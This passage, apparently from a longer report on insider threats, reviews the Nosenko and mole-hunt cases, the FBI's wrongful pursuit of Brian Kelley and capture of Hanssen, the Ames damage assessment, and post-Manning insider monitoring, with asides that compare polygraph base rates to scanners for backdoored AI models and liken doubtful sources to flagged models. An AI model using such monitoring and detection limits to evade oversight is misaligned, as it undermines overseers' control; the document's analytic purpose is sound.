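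Bagley's best evidence is what Nosenko said about Oswald. In July 1964 Nosenko denied that the KGB had kept Oswald under surveillance. In 1978 he said that Oswald's file filled seven or eight thick volumes because of the surveillance reports. Hart himself found the Oswald story incredible and advised the committee to disregard it. He still thought Nosenko had told it in good faith, since a KGB officer might not know what other parts of the service had done. Hart had once said in good faith that the CIA had not tried to assassinate Fidel Castro, because nobody had told him it had. Such ignorance could explain an honest mistake, but not why Nosenko gave two different accounts of a file he claimed to have read.

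Bagley also argued that Nosenko gave false information about how the KGB had caught two CIA agents in Moscow, and that this drew attention away from a traitor in the CIA. Investigators never found such a traitor, which weakens his argument. A top secret KGB wanted list from 1969, which the CIA later obtained, is evidence against his view. An extract in the CIA's *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (1974) records that a Soviet military court sentenced Nosenko to death in his absence in July 1964. The KGB might have staged the sentence, or hidden a secret operation from its own regional offices, but Bagley's theory becomes less plausible if it needs such an explanation for every document that contradicts it.

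Some of Bagley's complaints about the reviews were fair. He objected that Hart's team had not interviewed the counterintelligence analysts who had studied the case for years. MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public records, found that the version of Hart's report the CIA gave Congress was 27 pages shorter than the original and omitted every mention of Oswald. Bagley is less convincing on Angleton's role. He maintained that Angleton had opposed the harsh treatment, according to The Washington Times (2007). But Hart's chronology records that Angleton attended a meeting in March 1964 to plan the confinement and hostile interrogation, and that he inspected the Virginia site the following year.

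Nosenko was probably a genuine defector. Vanity, drinking and a poor memory explain most of his inconsistencies more simply than a plot does, and it would have been odd for the KGB to entrust such an important deception to a man who confused dates. Clearing him did not require believing everything he said. Hart believed he was a genuine defector but rejected his testimony on Oswald, and the CIA could have made the same distinction in 1964.

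### The hunt for moles

Golitsyn brought several dozen leads about Americans who might be working for the KGB, some of them supposedly inside the CIA. According to an internal CIA history, Angleton assigned the leads to a special investigation unit on his own staff. The evidence was often very weak. Golitsyn believed, for example, that the mole's name began with K.

The unit found no moles. Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering* reports the writer David Wise's conclusion that there were probably none to find and that the search damaged or destroyed the careers of more than 120 people. One of them was Richard Kovich, a promising officer in the Soviet division, whose career stalled under suspicion, according to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*.

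Peter Karlow, a decorated Second World War veteran, was the chief suspect. When investigators failed to prove anything against him, he asked for his job back, but Angleton insisted that the lack of proof did not exonerate him. The Philby case shows that Angleton was right about that, but he gave Karlow no way to clear his name, and the CIA forced Karlow to resign in 1963. The FBI later put Brian Kelley, another innocent CIA officer, in a similar position.

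The agency forced Angleton out at the end of 1974, during a scandal over domestic spying. Congress later passed a law, known as the Mole Relief Act, that allowed the CIA to compensate officers whom the hunt had harmed. Kovich received a payment, and Karlow received close to $500,000 in 1989, 26 years after he lost his job.

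## Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen: the wrong suspect and the real spy

In 1999 the FBI accused Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, of spying for Moscow. He was luckier than Peter Karlow and got his job back, because the FBI found the real spy, Robert Hanssen. Hanssen was an FBI agent who spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence and had been selling secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979.

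Two official inquiries followed Hanssen's arrest in February 2001. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, chaired by former FBI director William Webster, published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), which concentrates on Hanssen and the bureau's security. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) has more on the mistaken pursuit of Kelley, though its public summary is only 31 pages long and never names him. Kelley's side comes mainly from CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, a television report in which he and his lawyer spoke at length.

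### A search that left out the FBI

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly every important human source they had on the Soviet Union. The FBI set up a task force to find out who had exposed its two best sources, the KGB officers Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin. The bureau's records were so poor that the task force could not tell which FBI employees had known about the two men, and it investigated none. In September 1987 it still reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

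Later studies also looked for the spy outside the FBI. A 1988 review of more than 50 compromised FBI operations suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely explanation. In 1993 a joint CIA and FBI unit listed 40 CIA employees who had access to the lost operations, but made no comparable list for the FBI.

After the FBI arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames in 1994, it began looking for another spy, reportedly even more damaging than Ames. It decided early on that this spy also worked at the CIA. Yet it believed that he had betrayed some FBI operations, and it had other reasons to suspect its own employees. In 1993 the Russian government had complained that a man calling himself a disaffected FBI agent had approached one of its officers in a garage. The man was Hanssen, who followed the FBI's investigation of the incident on its computers until the investigation failed. The Justice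 Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search for the spy.

Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, suggested in February 1999 that the bureau look for a spy in its own ranks. He told CBS News that the bureau replied it was "99.9 percent sure" it had no spy. That was a poor estimate for the whole bureau, though it would have been reasonable for any single agent. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a spy, an agency of 10,000 people has about a 63% chance of employing at least one.

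### The case against Kelley, item by item

*Spy Hunt*, from the popular-history site Today I Found Out, describes a matrix that investigators used to cut about 100 suspects to seven and then to Kelley, whom they code-named Gray Deceiver. The site is not a strong source, but its account fits the inspector general's finding that the squad trusted its conclusion partly because it believed an "objective and scientific process" had produced it. If the list of suspects leaves out the spy, even careful scoring will put an innocent person at the top.

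The most serious item concerned Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Kelley's own work had broken the case, but someone warned the Russians before the FBI could catch Bloch in the act. Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the investigation and that the FBI had ruled out all of them except him. This reasoning works only if the leak came from the CIA, but it came from Hanssen, at the FBI.

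Kelley also seemed to know more than anyone else about several other compromised cases. A spy would need that kind of access, but so would a successful counterintelligence officer, and Kelley was one of the CIA's best. According to the popular-history account, the investigators explained away his record by supposing that he had exposed Bloch to hide his own spying.

When the FBI secretly searched Kelley's house in Vienna, Virginia, it found a hand-drawn map of Nottoway Park, where it had seen Russian agents operating. Investigators thought the marks on the map showed where he left documents, but the marks were his jogging routes. Investigators also counted it against him that he lived a tenth of a mile from the park, though Hanssen lived even closer. The map added little evidence beyond Kelley's address, because a man who lives beside a park is likely to run there.

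The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found it understandable that investigators initially suspected Kelley, given the information they had. It also mentioned his "ambiguous and sometimes suspicious behavior" without giving details, so there may have been more against him than is public. It mainly criticized the squad for becoming surer of his guilt even though an extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence.

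The investigators had a fairly accurate description of the spy. Early in 1999 they asked Kathleen Hunt, a former undercover colleague of Kelley's, whether he talked about diamonds, visited strip clubs or looked at internet pornography. All three fit Hanssen, whom the KGB had paid partly in diamonds. Hunt thought the questions outrageous. The mismatch between Kelley and the description was evidence that they had the wrong man, but they kept Kelley as their suspect.

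### How a passed polygraph became evidence of guilt

The FBI set several traps for Kelley. In one, it invented a defector and asked him to help with the case, provided he first took a polygraph (lie-detector) test. He passed. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators concluded that Kelley was "the ice man", a spy good enough to beat the machine. The journalist Pete Earley, who knew Kelley, tells the same story, but he too may well have heard it from Kelley.

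An FBI agent then came to Kelley's door posing as a Russian intelligence officer. He told Kelley that his "friends" were concerned, and offered him a passport and help in leaving the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning to a senior FBI official, who happened to be in charge of the hunt. Moustakas says the investigators decided that Kelley had seen through the trick, which they again attributed to skill.

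Some spies can pass a polygraph, and Ames had done it twice while working for Moscow. But a pass is evidence of guilt only if spies pass more often than innocent people do. If every spy passed and 84% of innocent people did, someone who thought Kelley as likely to be guilty as innocent should raise the chance of guilt only from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.84), or about 54%. On the same assumption, a failed test would have proved him innocent, which the investigators are unlikely to have accepted. If they really expected a spy to pass, they had no reason to give the test.

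The false Russian's visit was a better test, because an innocent officer would almost certainly report it, whereas a spy might run, wait or ask for instructions. A very careful spy might also report it, so Kelley's report did not prove his innocence, but it was hardly evidence of guilt. Investigators who counted it against him were making the same mistake as the officers who had dismissed the microphones that Nosenko revealed. CBS reports that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley was telling the truth.

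### Eighteen months at home

In August 1999 investigators called Kelley, who had not known he was a suspect, into CIA headquarters. They told him they knew he was a spy and what the KGB called him. One of them slammed down the jogging map, now stamped "secret", and told him to explain it. They threatened him with capital charges and told his sisters, daughters and colleagues that he worked for the Russians.

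The CIA suspended Kelley on full pay. CBS reports that he spent a year and a half at home, which matches the dates. Penguin Random House's description of *Spy*, David Wise's book on the case, says nearly two years. The suspension is fairly easy to defend because it cut off a suspect's access without deciding his guilt, and it kept him in his job. The accusations made to his family did far more harm and did nothing to protect secrets.

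The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report stating that Kelley was an important KGB spy, and asked whether the department could prosecute him. Several senior FBI managers doubted the claim, but they expected the department to decline for lack of evidence, and they let the report go out as written. The FBI also left out weaknesses in its evidence and setbacks in the investigation, so the prosecutors could not judge the case properly.

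In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across the case in the Automated Case Support system (ACS), the FBI's main database of investigations, and worked out Kelley's name within a day. He decided to "save" Kelley by warning the KGB. The investigation into the wrong man had helped bring Hanssen back to spying after a break of more than seven years, although he also needed the money.

### The file from Moscow

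The investigators hoped to prove the case against Kelley and eventually spread word in Moscow that the United States would pay well for information about the spy. A Russian source sold them a KGB file. Wise's publisher gives the price as $7 million.

The file included a tape of a telephone call between the spy and a Soviet handler. According to CBS, the investigators could hear that the voice was not Kelley's, but the hard-liners said he must have used an intermediary. Then someone from the FBI recognised the voice as Hanssen's. According to Time's *The FBI Spy*, the source also provided a piece of black plastic rubbish bag, on which laboratory experts found two fingerprints that matched Hanssen's.

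The FBI needed to watch Hanssen closely, so it offered him a senior post at headquarters, which he started in January 2001. In February agents found a package of $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a hidden drop site. Six days later they arrested him after he left documents at another site. Kelley heard about the arrest from his son, who had seen the news. The FBI exonerated Kelley, and he went back to the CIA, where he taught other officers about the mistakes in the case.

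David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS that he would not have done anything differently and that catching Hanssen showed his team had never stopped at Kelley. The Moscow operation partly supports him. Unlike the polygraph and the false Russian, it could produce evidence against someone else, and the investigators accepted that evidence when it came. But they had wanted the file to convict Kelley, and had spent years investigating him without taking the easier step of looking at FBI employees with access to the same secrets.

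### Clearance by finding the real culprit

Surveillance, searches, phone taps and traps had all failed to produce good evidence against Kelley. Each failure should have made his guilt seem less likely, but none could have cleared him completely. If the Justice Department had declined to prosecute and no file had arrived from Moscow, he would probably have stayed under suspicion, as Karlow did, because someone had betrayed those operations and the FBI would still have had no better suspect.

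The evidence against Hanssen cleared Kelley because it explained the leaks that had made him a suspect. Once investigators knew that Hanssen had leaked the Bloch case, it no longer mattered how many people at the CIA had known about it, and the map no longer looked suspicious. They did not have to decide whether Kelley was a good liar, because the new evidence did not depend on anything he had said.

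This works only for the losses that the culprit accounts for. Ames named Martynov and Motorin to the KGB in June 1985, and Hanssen named them again that October. An investigator who learned that Ames had betrayed the two men might reasonably have stopped looking and missed Hanssen. Before clearing anyone, investigators need to match the culprit to each leak, including those that already seem explained.

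Many people who come under suspicion can never be cleared as Kelley was, by the discovery of the real culprit. Investigators suspected him because operations had failed, so there was a culprit to find. Someone who fails a routine screening test may come under suspicion even though nothing has leaked.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The number of innocent people a screening test accuses depends heavily on how rare spies are. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses the example of an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and considers two thresholds for failing someone. The last row of this table can be calculated from the others.

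| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the stricter threshold, 80% of the spies and 16% of the loyal employees fail the test. With ten spies and 9,990 loyal employees, that means eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail, or about 200 loyal employees for every spy. The ratio is this high because there are so many more loyal employees than spies.

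Raising the threshold for failing someone reduces the false alarms to 39, but the test then misses eight of the ten spies. It now gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but passing everyone without a test would be right for 99.9%. About 95% of the people who fail are still innocent.

The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty. Of 10,000 such suspects, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones would fail at the stricter threshold, so a person who failed would have an 83% chance of being guilty. An examiner who has seen the polygraph work well on criminal suspects may therefore expect far too much of it when screening staff. The same arithmetic applies to any imperfect test for something rare, including scanners that look for backdoors in AI models, whose error rates a later section covers.

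Kelley was already a suspect when he took his test, so his pass meant more than a routine one would have. If the chance that he was guilty was 50% before the test, a pass at the stricter threshold would have reduced it to about 19%. A pass at the more lenient threshold would have reduced it only to about 45%, because most spies pass at that level. Anyone using a pass to restore trust needs to know how often guilty people pass.

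Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the one in the example. The council based its estimates on 57 studies, nearly all involving specific incidents such as mock crimes, and judged that these estimates almost certainly overstate accuracy in the field. Spies can learn to manipulate their responses. There is also evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others already believe them guilty, so a failed test is harder to interpret when the person is already under suspicion.

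The CIA had already experienced something like the council's example. After Ames's arrest, it tightened its polygraph programme and ended up with several hundred unresolved cases, according to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs. Some stayed open for years, delaying postings and promotions, and colleagues called the affected officers "ghosts". Investigators eventually closed all but a few of the cases as unrelated to counterintelligence.

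The National Research Council advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee. It noted that doctors can often follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one. There is no more accurate test to follow a polygraph, so investigators have to look at records, money and behaviour instead.

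### What the FBI had not checked

After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division had asked for random polygraphs of staff. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives, and the council's figures suggest that this worry was sensible. But the FBI also neglected checks that would have led to far fewer false accusations.

Hanssen searched ACS for his own name, his home address and the places where he left documents for the Russians. ACS logged these searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after someone had made an allegation. A loyal agent might look up his own name out of curiosity but would have little apparent reason to also look up a spy's drop sites, so checking the logs for this combination would have produced few false alarms. Hanssen told the Webster Commission's staff that he probably would not have made those queries if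 the FBI had been monitoring computer use.

Hanssen also deposited KGB cash in an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The bureau never asked him for a detailed financial disclosure, a requirement he later said would have deterred him more than anything else. He never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the FBI, and his only background reinvestigation came in 1996. The investigators did not interview him or see his personnel and security files, and nobody followed up on conflicting remarks about his money.

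Several colleagues and one relative had noticed suspicious behaviour by Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor did nothing. In 1992 Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer and then reported it as a demonstration of weak security. Some years later technicians found a password-breaking program on his computer, and he said he had needed it to install a colour printer. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying, mentioned the 1992 break-in to his debriefers in 1997, but the FBI did not pursue the lead because it already knew about the break-in.

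Szady argued that a computer break-in or an expensive home improvement does not make someone a spy. That is true of each incident by itself, and the important ones are easier to pick out in hindsight. But no FBI office was responsible for combining such reports, and Hanssen's security violations did not go into his personnel or security file. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that the bureau's security had been "based on trust". It also pointed out that the violations justified removing his access, whether or not he was a spy. The FBI could therefore have protected its secrets from him years before it had any evidence of espionage.

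The inspector general made 21 recommendations, including a permanent unit to look for spies inside the FBI and a central store for damaging information about employees. By then the bureau had created a Security Division and made a polygraph part of the reinvestigation every five years. It had also tested its top 500 managers, which left four cases to investigate. But it was still preparing financial disclosure, and ACS remained open to misuse. Less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest, following the terrorist attacks of September 2001, senior officials had removed some of the system's access restrictions to help investigators, with almost no input from security staff.

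The inspector general's follow-up four years later, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found uneven progress. The FBI was recording security violations better and working more closely with prosecutors. It had set up a unit to look for spies in its own ranks, but had given the unit two other programmes to run and refused to let it focus solely on finding spies. The central store of information was not fully working, and other offices often had discretion over what they told the unit. In the meantime, an FBI analyst, Leandro Aragoncillo, had used his office computer to download and print 101 sensitive documents over three and a half months and passed them to current and former officials in the Philippines.

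## Aldrich Ames: working out what a spy had damaged

The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames in February 1994, seven years before it caught Hanssen. The CIA then had to decide which of its agents, methods and past reports it could still trust, which took about a year and a half. The most troubling finding was that CIA officers had for years sent policymakers reports from agents they knew or suspected were working for Moscow, without warning the readers.

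Ames had run the Soviet branch of the CIA's counterintelligence group. He died in custody in January 2026, aged 84, and had earned more than $2.5 million from Moscow, according to Kyiv Post. Risen reports in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* that Ames betrayed ten agents in 1985, the year he started spying, and that at least nine of them died. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General says at least ten sources were executed because of him.

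Ames had shown plenty of warning signs. The CIA's inspector general found that he filed his accounts, contact reports and travel requests late or not at all. He also lived far beyond his visible means. Graves notes that a financial investigation helped to catch him, along with information from sources and an interagency inquiry.

### Starting from what Ames could see

CIA director James Woolsey ordered a damage assessment less than three weeks after Ames's arrest. In *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey re Damage Assessment* (Woolsey, 1994), he told Haver, a senior official who handled matters across the intelligence agencies, to work in two phases because of the coming prosecution. Haver's team would first list the classified information Ames might have had access to. It would then examine the consequences for the CIA's work with human sources and, if the evidence justified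 it, for the people who had relied on intelligence from those sources.

A sensible place to start is a list of everything the spy had access to, because investigators can compile it from job records and distribution lists without knowing what he took. The list sets an upper limit on what he could have betrayed, but it can be incomplete. John Deutch, who became director of the CIA in 1995, said that Ames had gone to "extraordinary lengths" to learn about American double-agent operations. A spy who questions his colleagues can learn things outside his official duties, which the list would miss.

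The next job was to work out how much of this material had reached Moscow. Ames talked after his arrest, and the list grew long. Deutch said it included the names of many agents, the techniques of double-agent operations, methods of communication, finished intelligence reports, arms-control papers, and cables from the State and Defense departments. But a spy's own account of the damage is unreliable. The New York Times story *C.I.A. Still in Dark on Spy's Damage* (1995) reports that Ames often did not know the real names or roles of the people he had betrayed. He also had reasons to play down the damage, and The Moscow Times' *Ames Secrets Did Not Harm Security* describes him doing so in a television interview from prison. Philby's partial confession had misled British ministers in much the same way thirty years earlier.

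Where records and testimony run out, assessors usually assume that the material was compromised. The CIA and FBI briefed the Defense Department's counterintelligence chiefs on 4 March 1994. CIA's *Ames Case* (1994), a memo written twelve days later, treated the department's operations as "probably compromised". The reasoning is similar to the earlier reasoning about removing a suspect. People may die if officers keep using a meeting place the Russians know about, whereas replacing a safe one wastes only time and money.

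Agents are much harder to replace than meeting places, and the team could not write them all off. It divided the CIA's Soviet agents into three groups: those Ames admitted betraying who had kept reporting, those he might have betrayed or helped the Soviets identify, and those who seemed untouched. It treated reports from the first group as suspect and reports from the third as credible. Most of the argument was about the second group.

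Even the untouched agents were less safe to trust than they looked. Ames had told Moscow how the CIA checked whether an agent was genuine, so passing those checks later was weaker evidence than the CIA might think. Hanssen had also been betraying agents, but he was arrested more than five years after the team finished, so the team could not have known whom he had exposed.

### Finding the people who had used the reports

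The team also had to find out how the agents' reports had influenced the thinking of their readers. According to CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a record of a meeting on 12 January 1995, the team asked the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the military services to list the "blue border" reports and sensitive memoranda that had had a major impact on their programmes, policies or doctrine between January 1985 and February 1994. Blue border reports were top secret, and couriers delivered them by hand, according to Cornwell's *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA* (1995).

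For each source Ames had compromised, the team planned to go through the case file and the reports that came after the betrayal, looking for signs that the Soviets had tampered with them. It would then ask the readers what difference the reports had made.

Someone at the meeting pointed out that reports are sometimes hard to recognise by their titles. This was a serious problem, because an officer who had read hundreds of reports over nine years, and had perhaps changed jobs several times, now had to pick out the ones that had changed his mind. The participants discussed this and decided to carry on as planned.

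The team hoped to have a draft by 1 May. In March the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, told an audience at Harvard Law School that the assessment was five or six months away and guaranteed it would make them "sick", according to The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Investigator Predicts More Ames Fallout*. In late August the New York Times reported that the agency still did not know the extent of the damage. One reason was that the Soviets had forced some of the men Ames betrayed to keep reporting to the CIA and feed it false information, so an agent who was still in touch might be reporting under duress.

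### Ninety-five reports without a warning

*Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995), issued on 31 October 1995, described three kinds of damage. Ames had caused the deaths of agents who could have helped Washington understand the Soviet Union at a crucial time. By revealing how American services handled their sources, he had made it harder to gather intelligence in other countries too. He had also made it possible for Moscow to pass selected information to Washington through agents it controlled.

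CIA officers had made this deception easier. The agency's rules let them pass on information from a double agent only if the report made the source's status clear. In December Deutch disclosed that 35 reports from Soviet double agents, and another 60 from agents the CIA had some suspicions about, had gone out without proper notice of the source's status. The team had identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994, so roughly one in ten lacked the warning it needed.

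Risen reports that three of the 95 went to the president. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said in November that presidents received eleven. The two men may have been counting different things. Deutch called the practice "an inexcusable lapse in elementary intelligence practices".

The rule let the CIA restrict a doubtful source, in the sense used earlier for flagged models. His reports could still circulate with a warning, so readers would know to discount them. When officers left out the warning, they in effect restored him to full trust.

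Accounts of why they did this differ. Powers argues in *The CIA* that the agency was hiding a disaster from the White House, the loss of its best Russian sources within about a year, which it could not explain. If the reports had stopped, the president would have asked what had happened. Powers admits that Deutch and Hitz had no proof of this that would stand up in court.

A more ordinary explanation is that the officers who handled the reports thought the intelligence was real, or that they had screened out the false parts, and a customer in the Defense Department kept asking for more. The Los Angeles Times article *Gates Says Aides Failed to Tell Him About Ames* reports that Robert Gates, one of the directors in those years, said the people responsible were four to six levels below him. The ordinary explanation fits the public evidence better because it does not require several directors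 to have joined a cover-up. It is also more worrying for anyone designing safeguards, since officers acting in good faith could do the same again.

Hitz wanted to hold twelve people accountable. The Michigan Daily's *CIA report* (1995) lists three former directors among them, Gates, James Woolsey and William Webster, who later chaired the commission on Hanssen. The three wrote to Deutch that nobody had told them about the suspect reports, and that Hitz had failed to mention the practice in an earlier report of his own. Deutch did not punish them. Eleven of the twelve had already retired, which limited what he could do. He reprimanded the one who remained, gave reprimands or warnings to four others, and barred two more from future employment, saying he would have dismissed them. He took no action against the other five.

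### Judgments that outlived the spy

Ames's arrest stopped the leaks, but the tainted reports were already in the files, and other people had used them to write estimates and plans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 1988 sees a 20% chance that a new Soviet fighter has an advanced radar. A trusted agent reports that it does. The analyst thinks such a report is four times as likely if the radar exists as if it does not, so he raises his estimate to 50%. A second agent says the same, and he raises it to 80%. If the KGB controlled both agents and would have sent both reports whether or not the radar existed, he should go back to 20%.

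To do that, he needs to know what he originally believed, which reports changed his view, and by how much. Estimates written in ordinary prose seldom include this information. By 1995 he may also have dismissed a sound report because it contradicted the two false ones, and that mistake would not appear on any list of tainted reports.

The Soviets had to mix true information into a controlled agent's reports to keep the agent believable, so the team also could not assume that all of the reports were false. If 18 of an agent's 20 reports were accurate, discarding all 20 would lose the 18 accurate ones, while keeping all 20 would retain two false reports that the accurate ones made more credible.

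Some of the damage was missing intelligence, which left no report to withdraw. The agents who died might have told US officials how far Soviet military technology had declined, or where Mikhail Gorbachev stood with the Communist hard-liners. Deutch said that the losses also made it harder to predict what Boris Yeltsin would do about nuclear proliferation and the other former Soviet republics. Analysts still had to assess these subjects, but with less information.

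### How much difference the reports made

Specter said that the tainted reports had inflated the United States' view of Soviet strength and might have cost "billions of dollars" in needless weapons. The assessment supported his first point. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), it concluded that disinformation had led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military capability, and Deutch told Congress that this had played a "substantial role in shaping the debate".

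Deutch was more cautious about what the government had done as a result. He said the effect on some weapons programmes was negligible, and on others "measurable, but only on the margin". He gave three examples of analysis that the reports had influenced: a study of American general-purpose forces, work that altered logistics and basing plans, and reporting that may have exaggerated Soviet research on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft. The team found no major case in which the Soviets had manoeuvred arms-control negotiators into giving up a weapon, or into accepting verification terms they would otherwise have refused.

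Pentagon officials thought even this overstated the effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies* points out that the F-22 fighter, often cited as an example of the supposed waste, was in development before Ames began spying. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer in the late 1980s, said military intelligence had influenced him more than CIA reports and that he had been under pressure to spend less. A Pentagon review in November 1995 found no policy or purchase that the tainted reports alone had shaped.

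The claim about billions of dollars was probably wrong, but these denials are weaker than they appear. The DIA and the military services had received blue border reports, which is why the assessment team asked them for lists. The military intelligence that Yockey preferred may therefore have drawn on the same tainted sources. The review's standard was also easy to meet, since a government rarely buys a fighter because of a single spy's report. And officials would have been embarrassed to admit that the KGB had influenced their decisions.

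Specter and Bob Kerrey, the Senate committee's vice-chairman, thought the assessment understated the damage. They objected that the team had not reviewed every report from suspect sources and had left out the State Department. Specter also quoted a defence official who put the cost of speeding up some purchases at about $200 million. The team's method would tend to produce an underestimate, because the team asked the military only for reports with a major impact. It may therefore have missed the combined effect of many reports that each shifted an opinion slightly.

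The State Department's absence from the team matters more if Powers is right about what Moscow wanted. He doubts that the KGB gained much by exaggerating Soviet strength, because the American arms build-up had already helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union. He suggests that the KGB may instead have used its agents to undermine Gorbachev's efforts to slow the arms race. This is speculation, but damage of that kind would have appeared mainly in diplomacy, which was the State Department's responsibility.

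The tainted reports probably strengthened opinions that many people in the Pentagon already held. If so, they did less damage than Specter feared, but the damage is harder to trace because people rarely remember a report that only confirmed what they thought.

### Procedures after Ames

Deutch said his most urgent task was to restore the CIA's credibility with its readers. He set up an independent review of sensitive reports from human sources, led by the National Intelligence Council, which works across the agencies. Until then, analysts and policymakers had depended on the division that ran the agents to tell them how good the agents were. Deutch also had analysts and counterintelligence officers help check agents from the start of each case, and he stopped promoting officers mainly for the number of agents they recruited. He promised better record-keeping too, which any later assessment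 would need.

Intelligence Community Directive 732, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Damage Assessments*, now governs this work. It dates from 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The directive requires an assessment after any actual or suspected unauthorised disclosure of classified intelligence that may harm national security. An agency therefore does not have to wait for a conviction, or even for proof, though its assessment must not unduly interfere with a criminal case.

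If the material came from one agency and affects no other agency, the head of that agency carries out the assessment. The agency head must first check with the National Counterintelligence Executive, a senior official in the office of the director of national intelligence, that no other agency is affected. If others are, they take part in a joint assessment, which the executive may lead.

The directive requires an assessment to contain ten things. Assessors must identify what someone exposed, explain how it happened, and evaluate the impact, including how much material was involved, how long the exposure lasted and how many organisations it affected. They estimate the harm to national security and look for foreign involvement. They also identify weaknesses in security, personnel management or computer systems that made the breach easier, judge how likely the material is to spread further,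 and say where more damage will follow if nobody acts. Finally, they make recommendations, where appropriate, and write a summary that can help limit the damage from future breaches.

Agencies can also carry out a narrower "equity review", which establishes what may have been lost, where it came from and who has an interest in it, but includes no analysis or recommendations. This resembles the inventory that Woolsey ordered first.

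All the affected agencies check a draft assessment for factual errors. The executive then sends them the finished version and shares its lessons more widely. Agency heads must carry out the assessment's recommended measures for limiting the damage and confirm to the director of national intelligence, through the executive, that they have done so. Requiring this confirmation is useful, given how many of the FBI's reforms remained unfinished years after Hanssen's arrest.

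But Directive 732 deals mainly with the loss of secrets, whereas Deutch's worst finding concerned false information entering intelligence reports. The directive allows, but does not require, an agency to order an assessment if someone has modified classified intelligence without authority. None of the ten items expressly requires assessors to find out which finished judgments relied on corrupted reports. In 1995, Haver's team asked the military which reports had changed its plans, and Graves proposes examining analysis that an AI model had shaped. A team could comply fully with the directive without doing either.

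## Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira: compartments, monitoring and ignored warnings

Ames and Hanssen passed secrets to Moscow in batches over many years. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden each copied huge numbers of documents within months and gave them to outsiders who published them. The US government responded by trying to limit how much a single insider could take. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, had a much more junior job than Snowden. His superiors repeatedly caught him looking into intelligence he did not need, but he kept his access.

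### Manning and the 2011 order

Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Agencies had opened more of their files to one another after the attacks of September 2001, so an analyst in Baghdad could read cables about countries unrelated to her work and copy them onto a disc without breaking into anything.

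President Obama signed an order in response on 7 October 2011. Dark Reading's *Executive order is designed to secure information sharing* links it to the WikiLeaks release and notes that some agencies already restricted removable memory devices. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 13587* (2011), still called for agencies to share classified information "immediately with authorized users around the world", but securely.

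The order required every agency with a classified network to appoint a senior official for the job, set up an insider-threat programme, and report each year on its own compliance. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), which was to write binding minimum standards within a year and assess how well agencies met them. The task force had to consult the head of an agency before examining that agency's systems.

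The secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) became jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks across the government. Less than a year later, Snowden began copying NSA files.

On 21 November 2012, about six weeks after the deadline, the president issued the standards with the White House memorandum *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). By then, Snowden had been copying files for about three months.

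### What monitoring records

The standards require agencies to monitor user activity on all classified networks. According to NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017), the monitoring software on each computer must be able to record keystrokes, capture the screen, copy the full content of emails and chats, and keep shadow copies of files. It must also let analysts set triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when a user does something unusual.

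Suppose an analyst writes a rule that raises an alert whenever someone copies more than 500 files to an external drive at night. The analyst can then check screen captures to see what the person was doing. Personnel records may show an innocent explanation, such as a new assignment or a night shift. Without one, the analyst refers the case to investigators. If there are signs that classified information may have reached a foreign power, the law requires the agency to tell the FBI immediately.

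This monitoring goes beyond the audit logs that most computer systems keep of events such as logins, downloads and print jobs. Such a log recorded Hanssen's searches for his own name, but nobody looked at it. Monitoring mainly limits the harm from bulk copying, because an analyst may notice it within hours and stop it before the insider has taken everything. It helps much less against someone who reads a few documents and remembers them.

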